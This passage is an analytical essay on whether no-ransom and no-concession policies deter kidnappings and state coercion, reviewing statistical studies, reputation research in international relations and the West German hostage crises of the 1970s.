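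Two observers can still interpret the same conduct in opposite ways. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (2026) describes how Chinese military exercises across the median line of the Taiwan Strait convinced many foreigners that China would use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it was unwilling to follow through on its threats. The article argues that people's existing feelings about a country may influence how resolved they think it is. Similarly, if a government with a history of paying ransoms refuses a demand, some kidnappers may conclude that its policy has changed, while others may think it would still pay for a different hostage.

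## Whether no-ransom policies reduce kidnappings

Threateners in a laboratory game can see exactly how a target responded to earlier threats, but real kidnappers and the researchers who study them have to rely on news reports and on governments that often deny paying. The best-known studies of real kidnappings compared different things, so most of their findings could be true at once, even though they seem to conflict. Brandt and colleagues concluded that concessions lead to many more kidnappings, while New America and Jenkins found little sign that a government protects its citizens by refusing.

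### Kidnappings after a concession

In 2012 David Cohen, a senior official at the US Treasury, said that kidnappers seemed to prefer not to take American or British hostages because they knew they would get no ransom. To test this, Brandt and colleagues compared the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say they never pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten "Concessionaires" whose governments reportedly do pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of the ten also belong to the EU group, so the results for those two groups are not independent.

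Jenkins reports the concession rates, meaning here the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession from anyone:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues studied the monthly rate of kidnappings in each group with a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. The Poisson part assumes that the number of kidnappings in any month varies randomly around an underlying average. If the average is two a month, a month with none and a month with four or more each come up about one time in seven, so neither is good evidence that anything has changed. A changepoint is a date when the underlying pattern shifts, perhaps because a war has begun. Researchers estimate these dates from the data, and the Bayesian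 method assigns a probability to each possible answer. They can then estimate how much the rate rose after kidnappers had won a negotiation, without confusing this with the effect of a sudden change in conditions.

Successful negotiations were followed by 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and by 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. According to Jenkins's summary, concessions raised the median kidnapping rate by 80% for the EU after 2006 and by 72% for the conceding countries after 2008. Brandt and colleagues estimated that the United States and Britain had avoided an 87% increase by refusing to make concessions.

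According to the paper's abstract, that last figure describes what follows kidnappers' successes within each group of countries, not a gap between paying and refusing countries. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a press release from the researchers' university, instead writes that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that didn't pay. If a group of countries suffered one kidnapping a month, an 87% increase would add nearly one more each month. This may be what Sandler meant by saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one". The United States still had more victims than any other country, 84 since 2001, and Sandler expected it to remain the main target whatever it did. On this account, the benefit of the American policy is the kidnappings it prevents, which nobody can count directly.

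The increase may not all come from reputation. A ransom gives kidnappers money as well as a reason to expect another payment. A group that is growing stronger might also take more hostages and win more concessions because its hostages are harder to rescue. Kidnappings would then rise along with successful negotiations even if kidnappers had learned nothing about who pays. Changepoints account for sudden shifts, but probably not for a gradual one like this.

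Research on the effect of ransom money is inconclusive. A 2025 article by Lohse and Nyga, as summarized in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa, JNIM and ISGS, between 2017 and 2023. In two instances, JNIM's attacks became more frequent or more intense in the 90 days after a ransom payment. This did not happen every time, and the article measured attacks in general rather than kidnappings.

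Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, examined 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. About a third of them involved negotiations, and the hostage-takers won at least part of what they wanted in 16%. For each country and year, Arin and colleagues took the logarithm of 1 plus the combined number of incidents, hostages and deaths. Their estimate implies that raising the share of incidents with negotiations by ten percentage points increases this sum, including the 1, by about 10%.

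They also concluded that failed negotiations encourage terrorists even more than successful ones, which would be a problem for a government that talks to kidnappers but won't pay. They base this on the finding that a 1% rise in the negotiation rate increases the index by 0.72%, compared with 0.37% for the success rate. But successes are half as common as negotiations, so a 1% rise in successes is a smaller change. For equal absolute changes in the two rates, the effects are nearly identical (0.98 and 1.04). A regression that included both rates supports their conclusion better, because the success rate no longer had a significant effect.

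The method can't detect complete deterrence, because a country has a negotiation rate only in years when somebody took hostages there (603 of the 3,500 country-years). If a policy of refusal kept hostage-takers away for a whole year, that year would drop out of the comparison. In monthly data for individual countries, negotiations were followed by more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

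### Which citizens kidnappers take

New America counted at least 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Jenkins used a different database, which lists 356 kidnappings of Americans, 149 of Britons, 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans from 1970 to 2016. Americans top both lists, although they and Britons should be near the bottom if kidnappers avoided people whose governments refuse to pay.

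Jenkins also summarises a 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, in which Loertscher and Milton found no noticeable rise in jihadist kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms. They suggest that kidnappers mostly take whichever foreigners they can reach. Jenkins adds that kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality until after the kidnapping.

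What happens to hostages depends heavily on their nationality. In New America's data, captors murdered 90 Westerners, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Hostility to the United States and Britain could explain part of the gap, but Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists view France similarly and still released French hostages far more often. This suggests that captors distinguished between governments that might pay and governments that wouldn't. At least some kidnappers, then, seem to have believed that the United States wouldn't pay and taken Americans anyway.

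| Study | Data | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Terrorist kidnappings, 1978–2013 | Kidnapping rates after kidnappers' successes and at other times | 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013 |
| Arin and colleagues | 1,448 hostage incidents, 1978–2005 | Years with more and less negotiation | More hostage-taking where negotiation is more common |
| New America | 1,185 Western hostages, 2001–2016 | Hostages from paying and refusing countries | No clear link between policy and numbers |
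| Jenkins | Kidnappings since 1970, country histories and other studies | Kidnappings under different policies | Little correlation |

These results can be reconciled. Suppose a French ransom encourages a group to kidnap more foreigners, and the group takes whoever it finds. French concessions would then be followed by more kidnappings of French citizens, as Brandt and colleagues found. But kidnappings of Americans would rise too, so comparing nationalities would not reveal the effect. A government that refuses to pay would then protect everyone a little, and its own citizens hardly more than anyone else's. Loertscher and Milton allow for this possibility. Arin and colleagues found no statistically significant effects of one country's negotiations on another, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule such effects out.

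### How equal counts can hide deterrence

Comparing countries' kidnapping totals can hide a no-ransom policy's effect because totals don't account for exposure, meaning how many of a country's citizens live or work within kidnappers' reach. Suppose kidnappers in one region take 20 people a year from each of two countries, one that refuses to pay ransoms and one that pays. If the refusing country has 10,000 citizens there and the paying country has 4,000, the yearly risk is 2 in 1,000 for the refusing country's citizens and 5 in 1,000 for the paying country's. At the paying country's rate, the refusing country would have 50 citizens kidnapped a year, so its policy may be preventing 30 kidnappings.

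Even these rates could mislead. The region might consist of a fairly safe capital, where kidnappers take 1 foreigner in 1,000 each year, and a desert, where they take 6 in 1,000.

| | Refusing country | Paying country |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens in the capital | 8,000 | 800 |
| Citizens in the desert | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Kidnappings in the capital | 8 | 0.8 |
| Kidnappings in the desert | 12 | 19.2 |
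| Total | 20 | 20 |

In this example, the kidnappers treat both nationalities alike, and the policy prevents no kidnappings. The paying country's citizens face a higher overall risk only because most of them work in the desert. Researchers therefore need to know both where people are and how many there are. Jenkins mentions both problems, noting that Americans and Britons may top the list because so many of them are abroad, and that kidnappers in North Africa may take more French citizens because more of them are there.

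Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same countries over time, but exposure also changes. The African Mirror's *Kidnapping crisis in West Africa shifts from foreign to local targets* reports on Laskaris and Walther's analysis of nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 countries. Most victims of ransom kidnappings were Westerners until the end of the 2010s. Abductions and forced disappearances have increased twentyfold since 2017, but kidnappers have turned to local people as foreigners have left or heeded travel warnings. Someone who counted only Western hostages could therefore credit deterrence for a decline that occurred because fewer Westerners were there to kidnap.

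### Secret payments and private payers

To measure what follows a concession, researchers need to know when one took place. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying terrorist ransoms*, reviewed 20 countries and found considerable differences between public statements and private practice. A payment can also stay hidden for decades. In January 1971 the Tupamaros, urban guerrillas in Uruguay, kidnapped the British ambassador, and they freed him eight months later although the government had released no prisoners. Jenkins writes that people saw this as a victory for refusing to concede. In 2002 a British newspaper reported that the release had followed a secret payment of £42,000 arranged by Salvador Allende, who was Chile's president in 1971.

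Mistakes like this can make refusal look less effective than it is. Suppose that each payment leads to an average of two further kidnappings and each refusal leads to one. If a third of the recorded refusals were really payments, and kidnappers know about those payments, the average after a recorded refusal is about 1.33. Each refusal then appears to prevent about 0.67 kidnappings instead of one.

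The recorded concession rates also suggest that paying and refusing countries differ less in practice than their reputations imply. In 2001–2013, 89% of cases with American hostages ended without a concession, compared with 76% for the concessionaires. If groups knew these rates and treated them as the chance of refusal, only those with b, the share of the ransom left after costs, between 0.76 and 0.89 would take the concessionaires' citizens but not Americans. Groups with a lower b would take neither, and groups with a higher b would take both. The true rates are uncertain, since some payments are secret and some kidnappers make no demand, but the effect of such a modest difference might easily not show up in a count of hostages by nationality.

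Families, employers and insurers pay most ransoms, not governments, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans in Jenkins's data, and Jenkins thinks most of them were gangs after cash. Such gangs don't care whether the money comes from a government or a family. The databases also miss many kidnappings. NBC Bay Area reports that criminals and terrorists kidnap 200 to 300 Americans a year, roughly as many as New America recorded in sixteen years.

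If a government refuses to pay ransoms but private parties will, kidnappers may change targets. Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, and guerrillas there began kidnapping company executives. They first demanded food for the poor, then cash, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A count of only kidnapped officials would make the government's policy look successful.

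Insurers try to keep ransoms down. The negotiating companies they bring in often secure a release for a fraction of the original demand, the researcher Tom Keatinge told the American broadcaster VOA. *Closing the Gap*, a paper Keatinge wrote with Anja Shortland for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, argues that government negotiations push ransoms up. It says that because the UN bans concessions to terrorists, governments that ignore the ban negotiate in secret, share little information and raise kidnappers' expectations.

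Smaller ransoms also make kidnappers easier to deter because kidnapping becomes less profitable. Keatinge and Shortland therefore suggest letting private negotiators handle terrorist kidnappings until governments are ready to enforce a complete ban. But a gang certain to receive a ransom still profits if the ransom exceeds its costs, so smaller ransoms alone are unlikely to end kidnapping. According to a study mentioned in Good Authority, private ransoms may have encouraged jihadist groups to take more Westerners.

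### Other motives and the risk of capture

Some kidnappers don't respond to a ransom policy. Jenkins attributes 18 of the 356 American cases to remote tribal groups or to individuals, some of them mentally or emotionally impaired, who probably didn't understand it. Other kidnappers exploit the policy by making demands they expect a government to reject, then blaming that government for the hostage's death. RUSI adds that terrorists mistreat hostages from refusing countries to put pressure on governments that do pay. An American hostage can therefore be worth taking even if Washington is certain to refuse, because the kidnappers expect another government to pay.

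Jenkins's histories of the 1970s suggest that policing affected kidnappings more than ransom policy did. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one after kidnappings in 1970. Kidnappers seemed to be learning to ask for more. Uruguay refused to free prisoners, but kidnappings continued there too. Kidnappings declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after security forces had used torture and arbitrary arrests to crush the guerrilla groups. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms, but kidnapping became rare once the authorities were catching almost every kidnapper.

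A decline can also have several causes. In HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life or Death Dramas*, Jenkins recalls that armed groups seized 48 embassies and other diplomatic buildings in the decade after the 1972 Munich Olympics. Such takeovers later declined as governments fortified their embassies and became less willing to concede. People took this as proof that refusal deters, though the fortifications alone might have had the same effect.

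Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This suggests that jihadists may be harder to deter by force than Latin American guerrillas or American criminals were. The finding doesn't directly contradict Jenkins, because killing some of a group's members is different from destroying the group.

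### When a state takes the hostage

Governments now hold most American captives. *Bringing Americans Home* (Richards, 2025), a report for the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation, identified 54 Americans held unjustly abroad at some point in 2024, 45 of them by governments. New detentions by governments rose from about 5 a year in 2005–2014 to about 11 a year in 2015–2024. New kidnappings by other groups fell from about 11 a year to 8, a difference that could be due to chance.

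The United States exchanges prisoners with other governments, and these exchanges accounted for eight of the 14 releases from state detention in 2024. Richards doesn't conclude that these concessions have encouraged more arrests, and describes existing research on concessions and exchanges as inconclusive. More cases may have become known because press coverage has grown and a law signed in 2020 set out criteria for wrongful detention.

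Falling numbers of captives are also poor evidence that exchanges are harmless. Northam (2024), reporting for NPR, quotes a speaker who sees "no correlation whatsoever" and adds that this fits the experience of Roger Carstens, the US hostage envoy, whose caseload had fallen from 54 to about 20. But a caseload falls whenever releases outnumber new cases, and exchanges produce releases. Richards's total fell from 47 to 36 during 2024 because 17 people came home and one died, while captors took seven more. Only new cases bear on deterrence. They fell from 21 in 2023 to seven in 2024, but some arrests become public only much later.

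A policy of refusal may also work differently against a state. *Hostage taking or hostage making* disputes the assumption that states plan these cases from the start. If officials arrest a foreigner for another reason and only later notice the prisoner's bargaining value, a refusal policy can't prevent the arrest, though it might give them less reason to prolong the detention. Unlike most kidnappers, states have known locations, trade and officials who travel, so a target can sanction them as well as refuse them. Good Authority, writing about the exchange that freed the basketball player Brittney Griner, says that findings about ransoms may apply to states but that existing research can't settle whether they do.

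### A government that changes its policy

The American record is the closest thing in these data to a test of a changed policy. Kidnappers won concessions in 23.1% of American cases in 1978–2000, a period that includes the secret arms sales to Iran, and in 10.7% of cases in 2001–2013. Britain's rate stayed at about 10% throughout. If past concessions do lasting damage, kidnappers after 2001 should have been more willing to take Americans than equally exposed Britons. But Brandt and colleagues put the two countries in one group, so their 87% estimate doesn't show whether kidnappers treated them differently.

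The raw counts don't settle the question either. In Jenkins's data, kidnappings of Americans fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the 2000s, while the United States was following its policy more closely. But Colombia and other Latin American countries, where kidnappers mainly wanted cash, dominated the figures for the 1990s, whereas most terrorist kidnappings in the 2000s took place in Iraq and Afghanistan. Because both the kidnappers and the Americans they took had changed, the fall may have had nothing to do with Washington's reputation.

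France's experience suggests that when a government starts refusing ransoms, many hostages may die before kidnappers believe the policy. After a failed attempt in 2010 to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, President Nicolas Sarkozy's government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after that raid. New America blames the new policy, but refusing to pay can't account for all twelve deaths, because at least five of the hostages, including Germaneau, died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for them. France also continued to pay in some cases, including to Islamic State in 2014, which gave kidnappers good reason to doubt that its policy had changed.

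Evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings doesn't show that ending concessions will undo the increase. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnappings is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters them. If Brandt and colleagues are right, a government that stops paying will at least avoid the kidnappings that further payments would have encouraged. But unlike a government with a long record of refusing, it may still attract kidnappers who know it has paid before and take its first few refusals for a bluff.

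A better test would take a country with a well-documented change of policy, compare its kidnappings before and after the change with those in a country that kept its old policy, and adjust for how exposed each country's citizens were. Even this test would struggle to detect a moderate effect. Jenkins's data contain about eight kidnappings of Americans a year. If a new policy reduced that to six, researchers would need about 13 years of data each from before and after the change to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant fall. If it halved the number, they would need about three years each. These figures assume that kidnappings happen independently and that nothing else changes, but few governments or kidnapping groups stay the same for 13 years.

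## What backing down in one crisis predicts about the next

Disputes between states offer a longer record than kidnappings do. When one state threatens another with force, the target's choice usually becomes public, and historians can often read how the threatening state interpreted it. Political scientists use the word resolve for a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. They have long disagreed about whether opponents judge a state's resolve by what it did in the last crisis. If opponents don't, backing down does little damage to a government's credibility.

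Leaders often assume that backing down in one crisis invites challenges in the next. Harry Truman defended American intervention in Korea by arguing that doing nothing would encourage aggressors elsewhere (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015, *Revisiting Reputation*). Schelling argued similarly that unanswered Soviet probes in one part of the world would lead to bolder ones in another.

### The sceptics' evidence

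In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War to see whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. He argued that leaders attribute an opponent's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome acts to the situation. By this reasoning, leaders who see an opponent retreat attribute it to circumstances and don't expect another retreat. Standing firm is unwelcome to the other side, so it can earn a reputation for resolve.

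This reverses Kreps and Wilson's model, in which a concession is conclusive evidence of an agent's type and a refusal is only suggestive. If Mercer is right, a kidnapper who has collected a ransom will think the government was under unusual pressure, and will attribute a later refusal to stubbornness. But as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out, an explanation based on circumstances can still predict behaviour, because the circumstances may recur. For example, a kidnapper who thinks a government paid because an election was near can wait for the next one.

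Mercer also studied the period before and during the Korean War. Appel (2013), in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, quotes Mercer's conclusion that leaders worried about their reputations but that these worries "were often mistaken". One of the worried leaders was Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that his country's credibility was at stake.

Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, examined German decisions in the appeasement crises of the 1930s. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and six months later they promised to defend Poland. This is one of the closest historical cases to a target that concedes and then announces a policy of refusal. According to Press, German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it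 shifted towards Germany, rather than judging the two countries by their record of keeping commitments. On this account, Britain and France needed more military strength, rather than a better record, to make their promise to Poland credible.

Press then studied the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, and again found no evidence that American policymakers used past Soviet retreats to predict what the Soviets would do. In a passage quoted on a Dartmouth web page, Press concludes that others will believe a threat backed by power and interest "even if the country has bluffed in the past". A company that applied this reasoning after paying to recover stolen data would buy better backups to make refusing cheaper than paying, and would not worry much about how the payment had looked.

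Press noticed that leaders in these cases who ignored their enemies' records still assumed that their enemies were studying theirs. *The Politics of “Credibility”*, an article in The American Conservative, discusses this finding and suggests that leaders may think of their opponents as more aggressive and irrational than themselves. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo see this as a problem for the sceptics, most of whom can't explain why so many leaders would believe in something that the sceptics say doesn't exist.

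### Why crisis records can hide a reputation

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that the sceptics looked for the wrong evidence of reputation. In formal models, a past retreat matters because it changes what observers believe about a state's interests. An observer who saw Britain give way at Munich might have concluded that Britain cared little about Eastern Europe, and in 1939 might have written only that Britain had no real interest in Poland. A historian reading that document would then conclude that the observer had judged Britain by its interests rather than its reputation, even though the observer's view of those interests came from Munich.

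Leaders already know an opponent's past behaviour when a crisis starts, so during the crisis they mostly discuss what they have just learned from troop movements and negotiations. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, wrongly reasoned that Britain would not fight, because it had made deals instead ever since Suez in 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. The junta had domestic reasons to invade as well, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it would probably have held back if it had not underestimated British resolve. The junta discussed Britain's record before the invasion, so a study of the crisis itself would have missed that discussion.

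An even greater difficulty is that a good reputation prevents crises, and nobody can study a crisis that didn't happen. Suppose 100 rivals consider threatening each of two governments, and both governments refuse every demand they receive. Sixty of the rivals are opportunists, who drop a demand 90% of the time after a refusal. The other forty are determined and drop it only 20% of the time. The opportunists leave the first government alone because they expect it to refuse, but they threaten the second because they expect it to concede.

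| | Government with a reputation for refusing | Government with a reputation for conceding |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from opportunists | 0 | 60 |
| Threats from determined rivals | 40 | 40 |
| Total crises | 40 | 100 |
| Crises in which the rival drops its demand | 8 (20%) | 62 (62%) |

A reputation for refusing prevented sixty crises, but a researcher who looked only at the crises that still occurred would wrongly conclude that it makes rivals less likely to back off.

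Governments that expect a concession to attract many new threats try hardest to avoid one, so the concessions that researchers observe come disproportionately from governments with less to lose. Renshon and colleagues note that this kind of selection generally makes reputational damage look smaller than it is. Another bias makes the damage look larger, because a weak state or one with many enemies is more likely both to back down and to face new threats, even if nobody pays attention to its record.

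### Two centuries of disputes

To get around the missing crises, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often new disputes began. Their data cover 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They tracked who started it because states that have backed down sometimes start disputes to restore their image. The Ford administration, for example, responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, soon after the defeat in Vietnam.

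A state was coded as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Ambiguous outcomes such as stalemates were left out.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had recently been in | More than twice as high |
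| The same, leaving out the country to which the state had yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

The second row addresses the most obvious objection, that some states get into many disputes and so have more chances both to yield and to face challenges. Yielding still predicted new challenges when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between pairs. This comparison doesn't rule out causes that change over time. A state that is losing resolve or allies might yield this year and attract a challenge next year for the same reason, and measures of national power would only partly capture this.

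The data contain about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so the chance that one particular country will challenge another in a given year is tiny, even when doubled. The increase matters most to a state with many potential challengers.

The evidence here is firmer for a reputation for weakness than for one for resolve, although Mercer's theory predicts that states can gain only a reputation for resolve. The damage from yielding appears whether or not the analysis adjusts for how many disputes a state has been in. The benefit of a past victory appears only with that adjustment and is close to zero without it.

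The third and fourth rows matter most for a target that has conceded. Bystanders draw conclusions from a concession, but weaker ones than the country that won it. Yielding over something other than territory had a far smaller effect on new territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). A government that has paid a ransom should therefore worry most about further ransom demands, especially from the same group. But the fifteenfold figure probably overstates how much other countries learn from a concession, since a neighbour that has won part of a disputed border may simply come back for the rest.

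One sceptic, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, accepts that America's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denies that the United States has to intervene in one country to coerce another. By this point the two sides disagree less about whether past behaviour matters than about how far it can be generalised to other crises.

### Separatists who watch one another

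A government with several restive minorities is in a position closer to the chain-store game than a state in a border dispute is, because each minority can watch how it treats the others. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (Walter, 2006) found that ethnic groups between 1940 and 2000 were significantly more likely to seek self-determination if the government had already given in to other separatists. *Building Reputation* (Walter, 2006), which covers separatist movements from 1956 to 2002, found that governments that refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* interprets Jakarta's wars against East Timor and Aceh as warnings to Indonesia's other minorities.

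Later researchers questioned these findings. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, describe a study which found that, after the Cold War, ethnic groups were no more likely to turn to violence when nearby groups had succeeded. They also suspect that one of Walter's sources contained too many groups that were already prone to rebel.

Bormann and Savun's data cover 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. Their coefficients imply that when one group wins autonomy, another group that has just seen it happen has about 15 times the usual odds of starting a territorial war. After they adjust for wealth, population, earlier wars and other differences, this falls to about four times. Much of the raw association therefore comes from the kind of country that grants autonomy.

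When one group won autonomy after fighting, other groups with neither autonomy nor a share in government became more likely to rebel, by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year. Groups that already had one or the other didn't respond. Autonomy granted in peacetime had no detectable effect on later rebellions, but that estimate is so imprecise that there is only weak evidence of a difference between the two kinds of concession.

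In the 1950s Nehru's government in India granted linguistic self-rule only to moderates who rejected violence. Other language groups then made their own demands without organised armed conflict. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists, and violent autonomy movements spread across the northeast. In 1989 a Bodo rebel leader said that the group chose violence because the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

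The other groups seem to have learned which methods worked, as well as whether the government would give way at all. A target that wants to stop yielding to threats may therefore still be able to grant peaceful requests, provided that it doesn't grant the same things to people who use force. Observers also have to be able to see that it treats the two differently. If a government frees prisoners a month after a kidnapper demands it, few observers will believe that it would have freed them anyway.

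### Whether a new leader starts afresh

If a reputation for backing down belonged to the leader, a state could lose it by replacing that leader. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared states whose conceding leader was still in office with states where that leader had left. They found no statistically significant difference in the effect of having backed down, so a change of leader did not seem to remove the reputation.

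Survey experiments by Renshon and colleagues suggest that a change of leader somewhat reduces the influence of a country's record. They asked 1,804 Americans about a country that had either stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes. When its leader had complete control over foreign policy, a record of standing firm raised the perceived chance that the country would do so again by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in power, and by 28 if the leader was new. The change of leader therefore removed a little under half of the record's influence. In a more detailed scenario about Iran, the difference between the same leader and a new one was only 11 points, or 5 if the leader had little influence.

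Danielle Lupton, a political scientist at Colgate University, used data on real crises to measure how long each leader went before the same foreign leader started another dispute with them. According to the abstracts in Women Also Know Stuff's *Danielle Lupton*, leaders who had responded more violently or severely to the first dispute went significantly longer. The effects for states were in the same direction but weaker and less consistent.

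These findings can fit together. Renshon and colleagues cite evidence that rivals are more likely to test new leaders. If a successor inherits only part of the state's bad record but is also tested more often, the two effects could cancel out, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would see no improvement. Lupton's analysis also follows the same two leaders from one dispute to the next, so it measures what an opponent learns from dealing with a particular person and is weaker evidence of what a stranger infers.

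Lupton's later book, which Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, examines how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev judged Presidents Eisenhower and then Kennedy. He assessed them differently and responded to what each said as well as what each did. Lupton argues that a state's existing reputation influences judgments of a leader most at the start, when observers know little else about the leader. A leader's early words and actions also have the most effect, and the impressions they create are hard to change later. Kennedy feared that the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs and a poor performance at the Vienna summit had already made him look weak.

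A new minister in a government that used to pay ransoms would therefore do best to announce a policy of refusal immediately. But Lupton also found that leaders who make firm statements and then fail to act on them lose credibility. The announcement makes the first kidnapping during the minister's term much more important, and a group that wants to test the policy has good reason to carry one out early.

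### How long the damage lasts and what a refusal proves

None of these studies establishes how quickly a concession stops mattering. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed that its weight falls by a tenth of the original amount each year, reaching zero after ten. They reasoned that the factors behind a state's resolve change over time, which is similar to the assumption in the replacement models. Their result held up when they tried other rates, but this doesn't show which rate is right. Bormann and Savun assumed that the signal halves every three years. The effect they report is close to zero after ten years largely because their formula leaves only a tenth of the signal by then.

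Theory is clearer about how much each refusal should count. In the models that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe, a demand separates targets resolved enough to reject it from those that accept. Suppose a target will refuse whenever the threatened harm is below some limit, and observers think every limit from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A new threatener can inflict a harm of 50. The table shows how likely this threatener should think a refusal is, ignoring the possibility that earlier refusals were for show.

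| What the threatener has seen | Possible limits | Chance of refusal now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | 50% |
| A refusal when the threatened harm was 10 | 10 to 100 | 56% |
| A refusal when the threatened harm was 40 | 40 to 100 | 83% |
| A concession when the threatened harm was 60 | 0 to 60 | 17% |
| A concession when the threatened harm was 90 | 0 to 90 | 44% |

Refusing a mild threat is weak evidence that a target would refuse a more severe one. Similarly, conceding under extreme pressure damages a target's credibility much less than conceding under moderate pressure, because even a fairly resolute target might give in to extreme pressure.

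There is little statistical evidence on whether standing firm does more for a reputation when it is harder to do. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention that Egypt lost the 1973 war militarily but gained politically, partly because attacking a stronger opponent showed its determination. But their measure of a good reputation counts a victory over a weak neighbour the same as one over a great power. Lupton's finding that severe responses bring longer periods of peace is closer to a test, though a severe response also hurts the challenger, who may stay away to avoid being hurt again. If difficulty does matter, a government that once paid a ransom would prove little by refusing to pay for a hostage it expected to rescue within days. A group able to hide its hostages for years would still want to test whether the government would refuse when no rescue was possible.

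## Governments and organisations that paid and later refused

Targets that have tried to stop conceding provide the most direct evidence on whether it can be done. Governments have relied on public statements, repeated refusals, laws against paying and new leaders, often in combination. West Germany is the best-documented case because historians can read records of its crisis meetings and the kidnappers later published their own account of why they changed tactics.

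### The Lorenz exchange

On 27 February 1975 the 2 June Movement, a left-wing armed group, kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the Christian Democrats' candidate for mayor of West Berlin. Dahlke (2007), in *„Nur eingeschränkte Krisenbereitschaft“*, reconstructed the official response from government files. The police could not surround the kidnappers, because they stayed hidden and communicated through the media. Within a week the authorities had flown five imprisoned militants to South Yemen with 120,000 marks, and the kidnappers had released Lorenz unharmed. West Germany had already given way in October 1972, when it freed the three surviving attackers from the Munich Olympics after Palestinian hijackers seized a Lufthansa plane.

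The interior ministry favoured the exchange on reasoning similar to Selten's backward induction. Its officials expected further attacks. They thought that the government would eventually have to give in to one of them, and that letting Lorenz die would therefore achieve nothing. They left out the main reason for refusing, which is that it might prevent some of those attacks.

After the exchange, the government did not promise never to make another. In answers drafted for journalists while Lorenz was still a captive, the ministry wrote that an earlier vow of refusal would not have prevented the kidnapping, and that the government might have to qualify any such vow in a real case. This was realistic, since a poll on 3 March found 56% of West Germans in favour of giving in and 31% against.

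In *»Ich würde wieder genauso handeln«*, an interview with Bärnthaler and Herwig (2013), Helmut Schmidt, the chancellor at the time, recalled approving the exchange while he had a fever and waking the next morning convinced that it was a mistake he must never repeat. Dahlke describes a less decisive Schmidt, who abstained at the crucial moment and could not have won a majority for refusing. The strongest advocates of the exchange were West Berlin's mayor, Klaus Schütz, and Helmut Kohl, who led the Christian Democrats and was a friend of Lorenz. Within two months Kohl was supporting refusal too, so West Germany changed its policy under the same leaders.

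### Three refusals

| Target of the attack | Demand | Government's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lorenz, February 1975 | Release of prisoners | Flew five of them abroad | Lorenz freed |
| Embassy in Stockholm, April 1975 | Release of 26 prisoners | Refused | Two diplomats killed |
| Hanns Martin Schleyer, September 1977 | Release of 11 prisoners | Refused | Schleyer murdered |
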